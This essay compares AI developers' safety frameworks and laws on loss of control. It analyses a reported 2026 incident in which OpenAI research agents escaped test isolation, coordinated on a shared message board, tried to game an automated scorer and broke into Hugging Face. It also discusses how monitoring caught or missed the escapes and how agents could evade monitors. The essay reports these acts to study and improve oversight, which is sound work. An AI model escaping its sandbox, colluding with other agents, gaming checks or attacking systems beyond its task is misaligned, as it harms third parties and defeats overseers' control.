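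Combining work and evasion skills makes the tiers hard to apply. Suppose one model can do an expert's job for a week but is very bad at hiding what it does, while another is mediocre at programming but very good at fooling monitors. Each has only one of the two kinds of skill needed for Tier 2, and OpenAI does not explain where either model belongs. The second may be more worrying if a company has given it access to something important. The single autonomy rating that OpenAI abandoned in 2025 made such models hard to classify in much the same way.

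OpenAI's tiers describe abilities and set no limit on how often a model may deceive people or resist control. The European code would have allowed OpenAI to include such a limit.

OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. Self-improvement is also the only one of these risks with thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The new category adds definitions for deception and escape, but OpenAI still treats only self-improvement as settled. This is an honest description of the science, but it is hard to see how an exploratory tier can be a firm basis for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

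### What changes in practice

The hypothetical model Larch copied itself to a rented server, and under the voluntary framework that result triggered nothing. Under the regulatory one, it probably would not put Larch in Tier 3, because nobody was trying to stop the model. But OpenAI would have to assess loss of control before releasing Larch, decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and document why. Someone who wanted to delay the release would no longer have to argue that the review should cover loss of control.

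Responsibility is also clearer. OpenAI names one of its American companies as responsible for compliance in the United States, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risks in Europe. OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

The document is much less specific about what happens at each tier. In it, OpenAI lists general safeguards and states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not match safeguards to tiers or forecast when models will reach each tier. The European code requires both in the full framework, so the AI Office may have details that the public does not. The document covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

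Having two frameworks may weaken OpenAI's voluntary one. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one California's law requires it to follow. The voluntary Preparedness Framework contains stricter promises, such as halting development if a model reaches Critical for self-improvement before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent, so if OpenAI broke this promise, California might have trouble treating that as a violation, although a misleading public statement about it could still be one. The European code would also apply, since it lets a signatory continue development only when the risk is acceptable.

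### Have the categories converged?

The laws have spread the "loss of control" label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the California law, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and "AI sabotage and loss of control", with tiers for each. Version 2.2 of its voluntary policy had dealt with loss of control only through AI research. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for companies that want to follow the European code, and it uses the code's four categories.

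OpenAI provides the best evidence that law caused the change, because its definition reuses the legal wording and its voluntary framework still had no such category when OpenAI published the new document. The evidence from Meta is less clear. Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, three months after California's law took effect, but it defined the risk in its own way and kept its earlier criteria for which risks to include.

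None of the three legal texts makes automated AI research a category of its own, although developers agree on it more than on any other sense of autonomy. The European text treats it as a possible cause of loss of control, and the two American state definitions omit it. Those state definitions might not cover a company whose research was speeding up dangerously while people still directed every project. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes listing automated research separately, on the grounds that it could amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

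The laws have done even less to align thresholds. Europe requires a company to have measurable risk tiers and to stop if it finds the risk unacceptable, but lets the company define the tiers and decide what is unacceptable. California and New York require a company to describe how it sets its thresholds. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define which disasters count and do not limit how capable a model may become. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions about loss of control, and both comply.

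There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because when the European code and SB 53 appeared in 2025, nobody had a well-tested measure of loss of control, and a number in a statute is harder to correct than one in a company's framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation argued within months that transparency was not enough, and Anthropic, which supported the state laws, now says the same. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's proposal would require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results. Neither state law lets a regulator block a model because of its capabilities.

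## What the categories cover and what they miss

The safeguards a developer must apply, and when they start, depend partly on whether it classes a danger as misuse or as something a model might do by itself. The distinction matters most for models that a company uses internally, because there is no public release to delay.

### A dangerous model that stays in-house

Suppose Google trains a model that reaches the company's cyber uplift level, and Google decides not to release it. Google's security engineers use the model every day to look for flaws in the company's software, so the model can read a lot of sensitive code and run programs on company machines.

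Version 3.1 of Google's framework still requires the company to secure the weights, but it requires an acceptable level of remaining misuse risk "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google therefore doesn't need a safety case for the engineers' use of the model, and it doesn't have to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Google would rely mainly on the staff controls described earlier to stop an engineer who wanted to launch an attack.

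This is a sensible way to deal with malicious users, since a few hundred screened employees are less likely to include an attacker than millions of strangers. It does nothing about a model that attacks something without instructions. For that, Google relies on its domain for machine learning R&D and misalignment, whose safeguards also cover high-risk internal use. The table shows what Google requires for a model at the cyber level:

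| Protection | Released | In-house only | In-house only, and also at the stealth level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate security for the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse safeguards and a safety case | Yes | No | No |
| Assessment of misalignment risk | No | No | Yes |

A model that is very good at hacking would probably also be good at getting around basic oversight, so it might well reach the stealth level too. But Google defines the two levels separately, so a high score on cyber tests doesn't by itself put a model at the stealth level.

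The timing of assessments is another weakness. Google commits to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, so the commitment never applies to a model that stays in-house. Google may test such a model anyway, since it says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate". It is also unclear how Google would classify a security test of an unfinished model. If the test counts as further development, Google doesn't require deployment safeguards for it under either domain.

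### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had set up many of the training environments to prevent agents from reaching the internet or contacting each other. The agents found ways to do both, and left each other messages on an improvised message board.

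In July, OpenAI tested one of these models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck asked other agents for help, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from those 198. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. The unreleased model led the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public model, also took part.

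OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the investigators found 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on the message board. Of these agents, 700 joined the attack.

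METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. Early reports had assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers themselves. The agents' effort was pointless, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

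Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found that its own agents were responsible.

The earlier formula for harm from a model's own actions assumed that runs are independent, but these runs were not. One agent hesitated because the target lay outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. A propensity measured by testing agents one at a time could therefore be far too low for agents that can talk to each other.

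### Which category it belonged to

No person asked for the attack, so it was not misuse in the ordinary sense. An event like this would fall under misalignment in Google's framework and probably under loss of control in the European code.

No single category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents' hacking skills fell under cybersecurity, which is a tracked category. Their ability to work for days and get around controls fell under long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which are only research categories. OpenAI later described the incident as a "warning shot" that current models could cause a loss of control, but the framework has no category for loss of control. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the failure was as much one of alignment as of security.

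The harm was also far below what the framework counts as severe. The break-in mattered as evidence of what OpenAI's models could do, and people then argued about whether the models had already reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Several experts thought an unreleased OpenAI model appeared to meet the company's Critical threshold. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Fortune, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the threshold supported this view. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the model was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

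OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said OpenAI would publish a technical report after finishing its review.

The case is stronger for the second of the threshold's two alternative conditions. The first covers exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnson acknowledged that this wording leaves room for dispute, because the flaws the agents used may not have been severe enough. The second covers carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. The agents seem to have come close to this, since nobody had even given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face.

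OpenAI could reply that the threshold describes what "the model" can do, whereas this took hundreds of agents working together with far more compute than its customers can buy. That would be a fair argument about the wording, but it wouldn't be reassuring, because OpenAI's own systems had made the combination possible.

On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was the first model it was designating as Critical, so it evidently never gave that rating to the model that led the break-in. The rating would have committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and paused some of its training, but without the rating it could decide case by case what to pause and for how long.

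### Harm with no human attacker

A cyber category that covers only misuse would miss the Hugging Face break-in. The main frameworks deal with this gap in different ways:

| Framework | No human attacker | Before release | Combined domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Misalignment safeguards linked to the cyber category | Safeguards before large-scale internal use at High in cyber, and during development at Critical | Misalignment safeguards when cyber skill and long-range autonomy occur together |
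| Google, version 3.1 | Stealth level and AI research levels | High-risk internal use, for misalignment and AI research only | Treats AI research as something that worsens other risks |
| Meta, version 2 | Loss of control as an outcome | Risk must be moderate or lower before further development of a Critical model | Starts from outcomes, which may need several abilities |

OpenAI stated its approach most clearly when it prepared Astra for release. It kept a single cyber category but listed two ways Astra could cause severe harm, through malicious users and through its own unauthorised actions. OpenAI requires protection against unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release.

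Misuse and autonomy risk need different evidence. To assess misuse, OpenAI measured how often models refused forbidden requests when testers tried to get around their safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures are weak evidence about an agent that starts an attack by itself, because there is no forbidden request to refuse.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorised actions from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did. The test measures propensity, and most capability thresholds include no such measurement.

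This result is still limited evidence. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. Zero attempts in 300 tests would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. Astra might also have recognised the situation as a test. OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already understood, and the next failure may look different.

Meta's loss-of-control category is less useful here than it sounds. In Meta's scenarios for failed monitoring, a model disables or evades its monitors, but OpenAI's main monitoring system was not running on these tests. Meta also counts an event as loss of control only if people have no feasible way to regain control, and OpenAI eventually stopped its agents. A similar break-in at Meta might therefore count only as a warning sign.

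### Harm before release

A safeguard that starts at release would never have applied to the model that led the break-in, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. OpenAI partly allows for this by requiring safeguards during development for models rated Critical, and before large-scale internal use for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, but it could have argued that running a test does not count as internal deployment.

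During dangerous-capability tests, a model may have the fewest restrictions just when its developer knows least about it. The developer runs these tests to find out which safeguards the model needs, so the tests come before the safeguards. Testers also deliberately remove some protections to see what the model can do without them.

In later experiments, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the missing protections in place, using the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. It found that the model's propensity to attack surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold. But a company that leaves these protections on during every test may underestimate what the model could do for someone who removed them. Isolation and monitoring are more useful for such tests because they can limit the damage without making the model less capable.

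OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest uses, and had not monitored all other work in which models used tools. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

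That result is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. OpenAI would also have needed someone to act on the alert.

Ordinary internal use can go wrong as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The small internal trial was useful because it revealed these problems, but it also meant that the company faced them before any public release.

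Google's rule for high-risk internal use would cover some such cases if the model had reached a level in the right domain. Meta's rule could apply even earlier, because Meta classes a model as Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Both companies would have to recognise the danger first, and Constantin reports that OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped.

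### Harm that combines domains

Two abilities can be dangerous together even if neither would be alarming alone. Suppose a model is only moderately helpful with biology and moderately good at deceiving people. It might fall below the threshold on separate tests for biology and manipulation and still help an attacker who needs some technical advice and a convincing story for a supplier that checks its customers.

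OpenAI faced a dispute over a combination of this kind five months before the break-in. Its GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach High in cybersecurity, and safety experts said the company had failed to put in place the required safeguards against misalignment. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that it needed these extra safeguards only when strong cyber skills occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

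On OpenAI's reading, the safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, an ability the company was still learning to measure. OpenAI treats it as a research category, and it has no agreed test, so a model that didn't demonstrate it might have lacked the ability or might not have been tested well enough. After the break-in, Johnson argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were.

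Copies of a model can also pool their work, and OpenAI found that agents doing so achieved more than any one of them was likely to achieve alone. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system. A tester who ran it 20 times would most likely see 20 failures. If 700 agents each tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50%, and a successful agent could tell the others through a shared message board.

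Google has some protection against both problems. It evaluates general abilities, such as tool use, in every domain, and it tries to test models with the kinds of software people are likely to build around them. These tests could include groups of agents, though Google does not specifically require that. Google also has no level for a model that falls slightly short in two domains at once.

Meta's approach may suit combinations better, because Meta starts from an outcome and considers what a model could contribute to it. An attack that needs both biology and deception would then be a single scenario, though Meta has to think of that scenario first.

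OpenAI has responded more directly to the problem of cooperating agents. As part of its regular security testing, it now has its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from. It is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

### What OpenAI changed

Most of OpenAI's changes, including the stronger isolation and wider monitoring described earlier, apply to dangers in any category. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

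OpenAI also changed its training. In its investigation, the company found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and for stopping safely. This change addresses a likely cause of the break-in, whereas isolation and monitoring mainly limit the consequences.

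A second escape tested some of the changes on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It adds that OpenAI now has a central control that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds.

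In July, OpenAI had needed more than a week to find out what its agents were doing, so this is a large improvement. But the isolation failed again, and the company still relied on catching the model after it got out.

### Breaches at other companies

*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's Claude breached three companies. OpenAI found further cases of its own agents escaping as it widened its investigation.

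Three developers with quite different frameworks disclosed the same kind of failure within a few weeks of each other. Meta had added loss of control to its framework in April, while OpenAI still had no such category in its main framework. This suggests that the common weakness was in how the companies ran their tests, and that adding a category does not by itself secure a test environment.

### How outside assessors score the frameworks

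Two independent assessments from before the break-ins looked at what the frameworks cover. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published scores for twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54% overall, three times the median of 18%.

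| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification, the area most closely related to coverage, has the lowest median score. It includes naming known risks, looking for unknown ones and working out how each could lead to harm. A company can therefore list all the usual categories and still score badly if it has no process for finding risks outside them.

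The governance scores are also relevant to the break-in, because someone has to respond when a danger does not fit a category. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Companies also have the most to gain from copying each other on governance, because the gap between the median and the ceiling is widest there.

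The scoring criteria come from a risk-management proposal that one of the study's authors helped develop, and applying them involved subjective judgment. The researchers assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A high score also doesn't guarantee safe practice, since Anthropic ranked first and its models still broke into three companies.

The Future of Life Institute compared five developers' 2025 frameworks with the requirements of the European code. For each, it described what the company had written about known risks, unknown risks and risk modelling, but gave no percentage scores. It found no published framework for three other developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so there were no categories to assess.

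The institute found that Google had not described a formal method for choosing its risk domains, and that Anthropic's policy did not specify how the company would identify new ones before releasing a model. Meta had the clearest process for unknown risks. It planned to hold workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios, then design tests for them. But Meta's framework had one of the shorter lists of risks, which did not yet include loss of control.

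In a companion set of indicators, the Future of Life Institute found that most thresholds were qualitative, and it found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests. xAI was the exception because it used numbers. Besides its limit on lying, it required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But xAI had not linked these numbers to threat scenarios or specific safeguards, so a reader could not tell what it would do if a model failed to meet them.

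### Too many categories, or too broad a category

Adding categories is not always an improvement, because one ability may count in several of them. A model that is good at breaking into computers could reach a cyber threshold, take over the servers it needs to replicate, and evade the monitors in a loss-of-control test. A company might then report one skill as three separate warnings.

Double-counting also inflates estimates of total harm. Suppose a developer expects 300 deaths from malicious users and 200 from agents that exceed their instructions. If 100 deaths appear in both figures, because a user orders a small attack and the agent makes it much larger, the correct total is 400, not 500.

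The error matters less for safeguards, since some work against several dangers. Google notes that protecting the model weights helps against both misuse and misalignment, and the company only has to do it once. The error matters more where each category requires its own tests and safety case. Evaluators may then spend weeks documenting the same hacking ability twice while nobody works on a risk outside the list.

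OpenAI avoided much of this duplication with Astra by assessing the model's cyber ability once, then considering separately how a malicious user or the model itself could cause harm with it. Its *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment". A single assessment works well when the same skill is dangerous in both cases, but it would not help with a propensity to deceive, which has no obvious place in a cyber test.

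A single broad category also avoids double-counting, but it may be too vague to trigger any action. A category called "dangerous autonomous behaviour" would certainly have covered the events at OpenAI, but staff could not have used it to decide whether an odd message between two agents was a reason to stop a training run. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly calls OpenAI's standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough.

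The weeks before the break-in illustrate the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' contact with each other meant.

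OpenAI had correctly treated the outage as a security fault and fixed it as one. A narrow rule might have done more than a new or broader category. A rule that stopped every run in which an agent reached the internet without permission would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
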